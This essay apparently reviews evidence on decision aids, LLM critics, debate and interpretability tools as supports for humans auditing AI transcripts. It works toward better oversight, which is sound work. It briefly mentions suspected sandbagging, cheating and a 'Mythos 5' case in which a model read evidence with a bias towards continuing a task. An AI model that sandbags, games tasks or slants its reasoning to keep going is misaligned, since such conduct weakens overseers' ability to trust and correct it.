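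*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a procedure based on Bayes' rule. Karvetski and Mandel report that participants' probabilities broke the rules of probability more often after they used ACH, and that their accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's. Participants also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence.

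Karvetski and Mandel's own trial used the graffiti cases and 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. The evidence came with labels such as "likely" and "fairly reliable" instead of exact figures, as it often does in intelligence work. ACH users were no more coherent than the control group. Their answers to pairs of cases with the same structure differed by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 in the control group, and the gap between the groups was just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they considered equally likely to be true or false had about a third of the effect of a claim they considered certain.

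Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment in which Whitesmith tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on an intelligence scenario. ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

John Wilcox and David Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments. They conclude that the method has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful. They advise agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel co-wrote several of the studies, so the review is not an independent check on them. But Cheikes and Whitesmith, who worked separately from him, also found no reliable reduction in bias, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

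### Considering the opposite, the premortem and other light techniques

Some techniques take only minutes, such as "consider the opposite," in which people ask themselves how they would have judged a piece of evidence if it had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, in which asking this question made people less likely to discount evidence against their views. It worked better than telling them to be fair and unbiased, which suggests that a specific question is more useful than a general warning.

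The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Williams and Mandel found in 2007 that people gave more accurate and coherent probabilities when the question mentioned both possibilities, as in "how likely is x rather than not x?" A review form for AI transcripts could easily word its questions this way. Dhami and colleagues also describe a video game that showed players how one-sided their search for evidence had been and let them practise. One session reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. They recommend these methods as alternatives to ACH, but their trial did not compare them with it.

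Klein devised the premortem for teams that have agreed on a plan but not yet started it. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, then the team shares the reasons and revises the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can speak more freely, because the exercise assumes that something went wrong.

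In 2010, Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the team was overconfident, but the experiment did not show that the reasons people gave were the right ones, or that premortems lead to better plans. The technique also needs adapting for diagnosis, where reviewers could imagine that their verdict on a transcript was wrong and explain which piece of evidence misled them.

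A short course in probability may help too. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts brief training in how to lay out and combine evidence. The proportion who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. He tested them immediately afterwards, so the study does not show whether the improvement lasted.

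Other corrections need no effort from the analyst. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so part of this is a mathematical effect. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes when applied to the analysts' figures, which it did not do for random numbers. Only adding the second and third analysts to a group reduced the error significantly, so a small panel of reviewers may be enough.

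### How defenders of structured techniques reply

Defenders can say that the trials measure the wrong thing. The National Academies list better teamwork and documented reasoning among the aims of structured techniques, and Heuer recommends ACH for controversial questions partly because it leaves an audit trail. A matrix lets a second reviewer see which item of evidence a verdict depends on, but the record is useful only if it shows how the analyst actually decided. In the British trial, the conclusions of nine of the 25 trained analysts did not match their matrices. The evidence on teamwork is thin. Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH and still showed confirmation bias. All the groups used ACH, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

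Another reply is that few people in the trials used the method properly. Only five of the 25 trained analysts based their conclusion solely on inconsistent evidence, as their training required. British Defence Intelligence's handbook also departs from this rule, telling analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. The trial tested ACH as people use it after half a day of training, which is what an organisation needs to know before adopting it. It does not show whether long practice would help.

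Critics also object to the small samples, particularly in the Iowa trial. Whitesmith points out that a study with fewer than 50 participants can still have enough statistical power. This is true for large effects, but most of these trials could have failed to detect an improvement of a few percentage points.

The most persuasive reply is that the tasks were artificial. The analysts in the British trial received all four hypotheses in advance, and the captured man had taken a truth serum, so Heuer's advice to think of more hypotheses and keep considering deception could not help them. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that fails on a simple problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That argument is reasonable for the scoring, but not for the steps that the simple problem made unnecessary, which are the ones an auditor looking for hidden misbehaviour needs most.

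Heuer wanted more testing of structured analytic techniques. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a blogger's summary of the handbook he wrote with Randolph Pherson, quotes their aim of setting out procedures for evaluating and validating the techniques. There is still little evidence on whether the techniques help people generate hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 27 junior engineers in which those using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than those using two other techniques. Some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH.

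## Decision aids that suggest, criticise or withhold a recommendation

Structured techniques leave analysts to think of hypotheses themselves, but software can suggest them. It can also criticise a person's work, or present the evidence and leave the person to decide. Each design carries some risk that people will follow the aid's advice when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance).

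### Lists of possibilities at the start

Doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these shape what they ask next. Most diagnostic software makes suggestions only after the doctor has gathered and entered information, so the suggestions depend on what the doctor thought worth recording. The doctor also has to realise that they need help. In a trial of one such program, Isabel, junior doctors in children's medicine sought and looked at its advice only about 2% of the time.

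*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether suggestions help more if doctors see them before they start asking for information. In the trial, 297 family doctors in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The doctors read a short introduction and then asked for any further information they wanted. One group worked unaided. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The third group gave a diagnosis, then saw which other diagnoses their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions and change their answer.

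Doctors diagnosed 63% of cases correctly without a list, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late list. The early list therefore produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, and doctors who saw it did not ask more questions or take longer. Only the early list was significantly better than no list. But the researchers compared each list with unaided work, and the four-percentage-point gap between the lists is too small to establish that early suggestions are better than late ones.

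The test also favoured the lists, which always included the right diagnosis. In every case a more common illness could explain some of the symptoms, but it was never the correct diagnosis. The trial therefore could not show how often a list of rarer diseases leads doctors to suspect one in a patient who has only a common illness. Someone who reviews AI transcripts with such a list would constantly risk suspecting a problem that isn't there, because most transcripts are harmless.

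A later, more realistic trial, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), built the list into a commercial medical records system and used actors as patients. Each of 34 London doctors saw six patients with the usual system and, on another day, six with the new tool. As soon as the doctor entered the patient's complaint, the tool listed 16 to 22 diagnoses, most common first, and it reordered them as the doctor recorded symptoms.

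The proportion of correct diagnoses rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and appropriate treatment or referral rose from 59% to 66%. Consultations lasted about 14 minutes with or without the tool. The doctors always used the tool on the second day, so practice could have helped them, although their accuracy did not rise significantly during either session.

The tool also changed how doctors kept records. With the usual system, nearly three-quarters of them recorded information only at the end of the consultation, when they had already settled on a diagnosis and might best remember what supported it. With the tool, they had to enter symptoms as they went along, and the average number of coded items rose from 1.6 to 12.4. Some of the improvement may have come from this rather than from the list. Recording evidence as they go would be a sensible habit for AI auditors in any case, since notes made before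 the verdict give a second reviewer a fairer record.

### When the right answer is missing

A diagnostic checklist used in practice will sometimes omit the right diagnosis. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such omissions in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same with a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right one for three of the six patients. The researchers told this group that the list might be incomplete.

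| | Control | Told to list alternatives | List without the right answer | List with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Right answer among the diagnoses the student wrote down | – | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Average confidence (10–100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Average time per patient (minutes:seconds) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

A list with the right diagnosis helped students a great deal, while the instruction to consider alternatives made no significant difference. Students who followed that instruction wrote down the right diagnosis for 69% of patients but chose it for only 53%, so some thought of the answer and then rejected it. Students with the incomplete list were significantly more confident than the control group but no more accurate. They may have been slightly less accurate, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

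The Mythos 5 case shows how easily a list of explanations could be incomplete. In July, a reviewer might have listed cheating, an honest misunderstanding and obedience to instructions. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence with a bias towards continuing, which would not have been on that list. A list for AI auditors should at least leave space for other explanations, but the Berlin students could add their own diagnoses and still became overconfident.

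A single suggestion seems to be more dangerous than a list. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* describes a randomised trial in which doctors received a diagnosis before they examined a simulated patient. A wrong one often led to a wrong final diagnosis. Doctors given any diagnosis in advance, right or wrong, asked fewer questions and rarely tested that diagnosis. Reviewers who open a transcript labelled "suspected sandbagging" are in much the same position.

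Nobody has established why early lists help. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) looked for changes in how doctors searched for and weighed information after seeing suggestions, and found no clear or consistent effect. The simplest explanation is that a list reminds people of something they had forgotten, and the Berlin results fit this. The 2022 study did find that confidence had a strong effect. Doctors who were very sure of their first diagnosis searched less, judged new information with more bias and changed their minds less often. It is therefore worth measuring how a list affects reviewers' confidence as well as their accuracy.

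### Criticism while the user works

A critiquing system lets the user do the task and comments on the result. The best-tested example comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, technologists check whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. They mix the patient's serum with several samples of cells with known properties, and work out from the pattern of reactions which antibodies are present. The task has strict rules, and a wrong answer can harm the patient.

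Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave one group of technologists a program that monitored their work as they solved antibody identification puzzles on a computer and interrupted when it detected a likely error. Another group worked without the program. Across four test cases, the group with the program made far fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). That group also did better on a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover, but this was only a trend.

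*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, describes how the program found errors. The program looked for mistaken and missed steps, and checked that technologists had used independent evidence to rule out every antibody they had not confirmed. It then checked whether the final answer explained all the reactions and, finally, whether it was likely for this patient. For example, anti-E very rarely occurs alone in patients with Rh-negative blood, so the program queried any answer of anti-E alone for such a patient.

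The review also describes an experiment by Guerlain's team that compared this critic with a version that did part of the work and left the technologist to check the result. When the software's knowledge was adequate, users of the two versions made about the same number of errors. In a case where it was inadequate, misdiagnoses rose by 29% among users of the automated version, while the performance of those using the critic did not get worse.

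Technologists at every skill level made more errors with the automated version in this case, but perhaps for different reasons. Some didn't know enough to see that the software's method did not apply. Others knew a similar method but misunderstood what the software could do, because they had not been getting the regular comments on their own work that would have taught them the software's limits. Those who knew as much as the software may have trusted it too much.

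This is good evidence for having people form their own judgment before software assesses it, but it comes largely from one kind of puzzle, and the software's knowledge was inadequate in only one case. The technologists could also check each criticism against the reactions in front of them. When software criticises an auditor's reading of a transcript, the auditor often has no comparable way to tell whether the criticism is right.

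### When to interrupt

Decision aids that criticise an expert's plan can also spare the expert the annoyance of correcting a machine. Doctors who used ONCOCIN, an early program that recommended treatment plans, complained most often about having to override it. Its designers reversed the process so that the doctor entered a plan and the program commented only if its own plan differed enough to matter.

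Designers still have to decide when the criticism should appear. Irandoust describes a study of design software in which people had to ask for criticism, and often did so only when the mistake was already too hard to repair. Software that interrupts avoids this delay but can break the user's concentration. One group of developers concluded that the software should intervene when the user has made a choice that may be poor and that later choices are likely to depend on. For example, it might interrupt an AI auditor who has decided that a model misunderstood its instructions and is about to choose which other transcripts to read on that basis. It could leave criticism of minor points in the auditor's notes until later.

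Timing helps to explain why the blood-bank critic succeeded and the late list in the family doctors' trial did little. The list appeared after the doctor had finished, and named other illnesses without identifying any mistake. The critic responded to particular errors while the technologist was still working. The tasks also differed. Irandoust argues that a critic can work with partial knowledge if the task has rules it can check, and that critics have been less successful in general medical diagnosis, where partial knowledge is less useful.

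People who criticise from an incomplete record face a similar limit. In a study that Irandoust cites, Kuilboer and colleagues asked reviewers to comment on family doctors' decisions at 87 visits, using only the medical records. The reviewers asked for more information 90 times, and the doctors supplied it in 64% of cases. The reviewers then left 74% of their comments unchanged, altered the rest and added 15 new ones. A critic that has only a transcript should therefore name the missing fact that would change its criticism, so that the auditor can look for it.

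An expert's disagreement with a critic can also be useful. One study found that experienced designers often responded to criticism they rejected by explaining their decision. An AI oversight tool could save this explanation with the verdict, so a second reviewer would know which objection the first had considered and why they dismissed it.

### Committing or waiting before the advice

Some designs leave the recommendation unchanged but make people think before they see it, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one version, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the recommendation, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Other participants received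 the recommendation immediately, with an explanation or a statement of how certain the AI was.

People in the forcing groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who simply received explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who scored highly on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Such a design may therefore help an organisation's more reflective reviewers most, and reviewers in general may dislike using it.

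People can rely less on an AI tool's wrong advice without making better decisions overall. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance only slightly and did not produce a statistically significant difference in task performance. Suppose, for example, that an AI tool judges 100 transcripts to be acceptable or unacceptable, and is right about 80 of them. A reviewer who accepts 76 of the right verdicts and 15 of the 20 wrong ones reaches the correct conclusion 81 times. If the reviewer has to judge each transcript before seeing the tool's verdict, they might accept 71 of the right verdicts and only 10 of the wrong ones. They would still be correct 81 times, because they would reject five more wrong verdicts but also five more right ones.

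In this example, overreliance has fallen by a third, but the reviewer now rejects nine correct verdicts instead of four. The new design is still better if the tool mostly errs by excusing serious misbehaviour and the reviewer mostly errs by raising false alarms, but it is worse if the reverse is true. An organisation cannot tell which applies from the total number of correct verdicts, so it needs to count the two kinds of error separately.

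Committing to a judgment first can also make good advice less effective. The doctors who received the list late, after giving a diagnosis, were only two points more accurate than doctors with no list. A tool could still combine an early list with a late recommendation, by offering several possible explanations before the reviewer reads a transcript and withholding its own verdict until the reviewer has recorded one.

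People may need more than time to form a useful judgment of their own. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked 90 members of the public in each of two studies to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Participants studied charts of the planned landing, gave their own verdict, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. Some had first seen information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of that group also had to answer questions about it.

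The AI was always right about the landing in the first study and right 60% of the time in the second, where it failed under one condition. Participants who had seen the background information made better decisions both before and after they saw the AI's verdict, and were better at recognising when the AI would fail.

Part of the difference may be due to extra advice from the AI. Participants who received the background information also had to judge whether conditions were safe, and then saw the AI's answer to the same question, which was always correct. The others never received this advice. All participants committed to a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the studies could not show whether committing first helps. The studies do suggest that a reviewer should learn what task a model had and what access it was given before reading a tool's summary of what went wrong.

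### Evidence without a verdict

Miller goes further and proposes that many aids stop giving recommendations. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always says what to do and explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never says which to choose. When Miller described them in a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

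Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. The user proposes a hypothesis, or the tool helps narrow many options to a manageable set. For each hypothesis the user considers, the tool presents the evidence for and against it. The user compares the hypotheses, perhaps adds another, and decides. Conventional explanations give only the evidence for the machine's recommendation and against the alternatives, which he regards as a form of persuasion. The Navy's evidence panel worked similarly to evaluative AI, although it offered a fixed set of conclusions.

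Miller's case rests partly on the failure of explanations. In several experiments, most people did not engage with an AI system's explanations, and those who did could become overconfident. In one experiment, this happened even when the explanations contained no useful information. In Miller's own work with expert board-game players, many paid little attention to the recommendations or the explanations, and their decisions did not improve significantly.

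Miller also argues, based on the data/frame theory of sensemaking, that recommendations interrupt the way people reason. A doctor wants to explain the patient's symptoms, but a recommendation means they also have to explain why the machine reached its diagnosis. Evidence about the possible illnesses keeps their attention on the patient. He warns against designs that try to suppress intuition, citing a study of stomach and bowel disorders in which intuitive diagnosis was more accurate than methodically testing hypotheses. That study is weaker support than it seems if doctors rely on intuition mainly for familiar cases.

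One way of producing the evidence uses the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. The weight of a piece of evidence E for a hypothesis H is:

weight = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The weight of a piece of evidence is positive if it supports the hypothesis, negative if it counts against it, and zero if it makes no difference. Le, Miller and colleagues built a tool on this principle and tested it in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right. The result supports Miller's proposal, but he helped run the test.

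Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested a related design on investment decisions. Participants used one AI system that recommended what to do and another that built on the reasons they had given for their own plan. The system that built on their reasons fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that made recommendations offered more new ideas and took less effort. This trade-off is serious for an auditor, because a tool that only develops the auditor's own reasoning may never suggest an explanation the auditor has missed.

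Evaluative AI has the same weakness when the user supplies all the hypotheses. An auditor who considers only "cheating" and "misunderstanding" will receive evidence about both, but nothing about a third possibility. Listing possible hypotheses early is the obvious remedy, and the trials with doctors support it better than any trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses supports that method. The tool's choice of evidence can also steer the user almost as strongly as a recommendation would, for example if it omits an important piece of evidence or presents five strong points against a hypothesis and one weak point in favour.

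The approach is also slow. Miller recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore and for which a person is accountable. It suits an audit before release, but not the first pass through hundreds of millions of transcripts, and somebody still has to decide which transcripts to examine this way.

### What users want, and what experiments measure

Airline pilots gave a different reason to doubt that only the moment of decision matters. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed professional pilots two mock-ups of a tool for choosing where to land in an emergency, such as a passenger's heart attack. One ranked nearby airports by criteria the pilot had set, and the other only drew attention to facts the pilot should know.

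On a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not retract fully, so the aircraft burned more fuel than usual. The captain could have landed at Zagreb but tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. A tool that ranked airports when the emergency arose might have helped, but so might one that continuously showed how far the aircraft could fly on its remaining fuel.

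The pilots said they would not trust a tool blindly, but they also did not want to work out how far to trust it during an emergency. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tool should support pilots throughout the flight, so that they understand the situation before they have to choose, and that pilots should be able to direct it. The study collected opinions about mock-ups and did not measure decisions. But the point about trust also applies to AI auditors, who can learn how often a tool is wrong, and on what kinds of transcript, by trying it on cases with known answers well before a release deadline.

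*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of AI tools for doctors overlook some of the ways a tool can be valuable because they concentrate on trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy at the task the AI was trained for. It calls for tests in realistic conditions that suit the profession. The same criticism applies to much of the evidence on cognitive forcing and evaluative AI, which comes from experiments where people make one isolated choice after another. In practice, an auditor can run another test, ask a colleague or leave a case open, and a tool that prompts them to do so may be useful even if it does not change their first verdict.

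### Language models as critics

The blood-bank critic could check only what its designers had written rules for, whereas a language model can criticise almost any text, including another model's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries. These criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that people had written to mislead. The researchers also found signs that models detected flaws they did not describe, so the absence of criticism is weak evidence that work is sound.

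OpenAI later trained models to find errors in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle mistakes into AI-written code, then described each mistake as if they had just found it. This gave the researchers examples with known answers. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' criticism to a human's in 63% of cases. The models also caught more errors than contractors paid to review code.

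The critic found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, even though most of the data was not code. But it also reported errors that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject sound work. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, at least where they can check a criticism by reading or running the code. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to how many errors current models would catch or invent.

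Invented faults matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose ten transcripts in 1,000 contain serious misbehaviour. A critic that finds nine of them but invents a fault in 5% of the other 990 produces about 50 false reports, so only about 15% of its reports are correct. A reviewer who learns this may start to dismiss the reports, and will eventually dismiss a correct one.

A reviewer may also believe a false report because the critic argues for it well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Reviewing a transcript is a different task, and a reviewer has evidence to check, but expertise may not protect them. A persuasive but mistaken AI critic could talk a reviewer out of a correct verdict. The blood-bank program was much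 less likely to do this because its messages were short and about particular reactions.

One response is to have a second model argue against the critic. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judges could not read in full. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and training the debaters to be more persuasive helped judges identify the truth. Persuasiveness therefore seems less dangerous when another model can present counterarguments. However, the debaters could quote the text to support their arguments, and one of the two answers was always right.

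A simpler safeguard is to make criticism easy to check. The critic could quote the transcript line it objects to, predict what the auditor would find if the criticism were correct, and withhold an overall verdict until the auditor has checked. In the Mythos 5 case, a critic of the July verdict could have proposed the reruns that Anthropic later carried out. The auditor could then have judged the criticism by their results, regardless of how well it was argued.

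## Interpretability tools in the hands of their users

An auditor can check a critic's objection by reading the transcript line it refers to. The output of an interpretability tool is harder to check because it describes something inside the model that the auditor cannot see. Much of the evidence on how people handle such output comes from data scientists, who use charts to see what a statistical model has learned.

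In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they used one of two popular tools to examine a model. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One tool displays a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, such as age or education. The other, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction by a model too complex to read directly.

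The researchers had first interviewed six data scientists about what commonly goes wrong in their work, and built six of these problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as people often do when values are missing. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be well paid, and the charts showed a sharp spike at that age.

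Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 questioned the spike, and only one noticed that the same type of job appeared under three names. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that age 38 had the largest effect and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with the chart and concluded, "All's good!" The test and the chart used the same faulty data, so their agreement was not evidence that the data was sound.

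In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine-learning experience answered questions about the same models and charts. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not find the explanations less reasonable or voice more suspicions, and they considered the model just as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a favourable deployment rating.

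Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score on the chart for a single prediction meant, and 1.9% could do so for the other charts. About half misunderstood the scores completely. GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, and people who read them more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, so a clearer display may prevent some misplaced trust.

### Designing for sensemaking

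In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) responded to such findings by arguing that designers focus too much on the explanation and too little on the person reading it. They draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, whose account of sensemaking gives more weight than the data/frame theory does to people's identity, colleagues and emotions. Weick argued that people want an account good enough to act on, so they prefer a plausible story to a search for the accurate one. Kaur and colleagues infer that someone who receives a plausible explanation will probably stop looking. They also expect an explanation to do harm if it appears before the user has thought about the prediction.

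Their example is a radiologist using a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The software adds a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. Here it highlights the lungs, but also markings near the edge that depend on how the hospital took the image. These markings correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, so the model had learned to use them as a shortcut. A radiologist who notices that they are highlighted might assume the patient coughed during the scan and accept the prediction.

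Kaur and colleagues take their remedies from organisations that do dangerous work but rarely have accidents, such as air traffic control. A tool could show cases with similar inputs but different outcomes, or the inputs that mattered least to a prediction. Several people could review a prediction separately before discussing it. The tool could also prompt users to consider whether an explanation makes sense.

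These proposals are supported by invented scenarios rather than trials. Separate reviews are the most promising, since averaging the judgments of even a few intelligence analysts reduced their errors. Asking whether an explanation makes sense seems much weaker, because the participant who accepted the spike at age 38 had already decided that it made sense.

Another popular idea is to make tools interactive so that users explore instead of glancing at a chart. Users like this. In *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019), data scientists who tried an interactive tool asked to use it in their own work. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether interactivity helps. They assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners to five groups and asked each five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model. One group had no ready-made explanations, two had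 static charts, and two had interactive tools that let them change a person's details and see the new prediction.

| | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Interactive, with GAM | Interactive, with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Time (minutes) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

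People with a tool were faster and less accurate. The interactive tools took more effort than the static charts but did not improve results. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, or stopping at the first good-enough answer. Satisficing served the fire commanders well, but they had learned from years of fires what was good enough, and the practitioners had no such experience with these charts.

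The test was somewhat unfair to the tools. For each question, the researchers wrote one wrong answer that would look right on the charts, which would mislead mainly people who had charts. The group without a tool also chose to spend far more time on the problem. Hints probably do not explain that group's advantage, because the interactive groups used just as many.

This group could still get explanations, but had to find them or write code to produce them. Its better results are therefore consistent with the claim that explanations do harm when they come too early. Nobody has shown this directly. Doing so would require giving people the same chart at different times.

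### How a label becomes a frame

Language models need different tools because their inputs are text and their internal activity has no obvious units. A model internally represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a strength at each token, usually zero. Training produces the features without anyone deciding what they stand for, so researchers must work that out afterwards.

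*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes the usual method of labelling a feature, which is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model summarise them. Users then see a short label and a few of those texts. In the terms of data/frame theory, the example texts are anchors and the label is a frame. Users who accept the label will use it to interpret every later appearance of the feature.

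*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a feature whose strongest activations all relate to the Space Shuttle, so "Space Shuttle" is the obvious label. Some of its weaker activations are also on text about spacecraft, but others are on the word "shuttle" in a passage unrelated to space and on "enterprise" in a passage about USS Enterprise, an aircraft carrier that shares its name with one of the shuttles.

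A rival label would be "words associated with the Space Shuttle, whatever they mean here". The strongest examples are equally likely under both labels, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so users can't choose between the labels from those examples, however many the tool displays. The aircraft carrier example favors the second label because it is expected under that label but surprising under the first.

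Suppose the feature is active on 1,000 tokens in a collection of text, and the tool shows the 20 with the strongest activations. All 20 concern the Space Shuttle, but only 550 of the other 980 do. The label therefore fits every example the user sees but only 57% of the tokens overall. An auditor who finds the feature in a new transcript will probably see it at an ordinary strength, where the label is less reliable.

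The same paper describes a feature that is most active on text about nuclear weapons but at lower strengths seems to respond to international conflict in general, a pattern described there as common. A wrong label about shuttles would do little harm, but wrongly labelling a feature "deception" could lead an auditor to suspect a model that was only summarising a detective novel.

Automated checks can share this weakness. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a feature has one clear meaning. The model's instructions describe the most strongly activated words in each example as "primary evidence" and other active words as supporting evidence. Sensibly, they also include being wary of vague labels and looking for counterexamples. But the model can find counterexamples only in the texts it receives, so those texts need to cover the whole range of activation.

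### Plausible explanations that were wrong

Researchers had found similar problems in older tools. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned. Some popular methods still produced much the same saliency maps, because they were mostly picking out edges in the image. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, from 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the text that most strongly activated parts of BERT, an early language model. The examples from one collection of text often suggested a clear concept, but those from another suggested a different one.

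Both results are old, but sparse autoencoders still have both problems. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. A readable label may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that was identified in chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text. The paper uses an imaginary translation model to explain why this can happen. In the model's training text, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and one of its neurons is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. An auditor could read the neuron as "doctor", which would mean that the model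 infers gender from profession, or as "male", which would be harmless. Testing the model on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor could distinguish the two readings, but the training text contains no such sentence.

Some tools skip features and have a language model explain an AI agent's behaviour in ordinary sentences. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested this with an agent that adjusted electricity generation to German demand. They chose occasions when the agent had moved in the wrong direction although it had a better option. They asked three language models to explain these actions and gave them misleading context implying that the agent had been right. The models justified the wrong action in 80–95% of cases.

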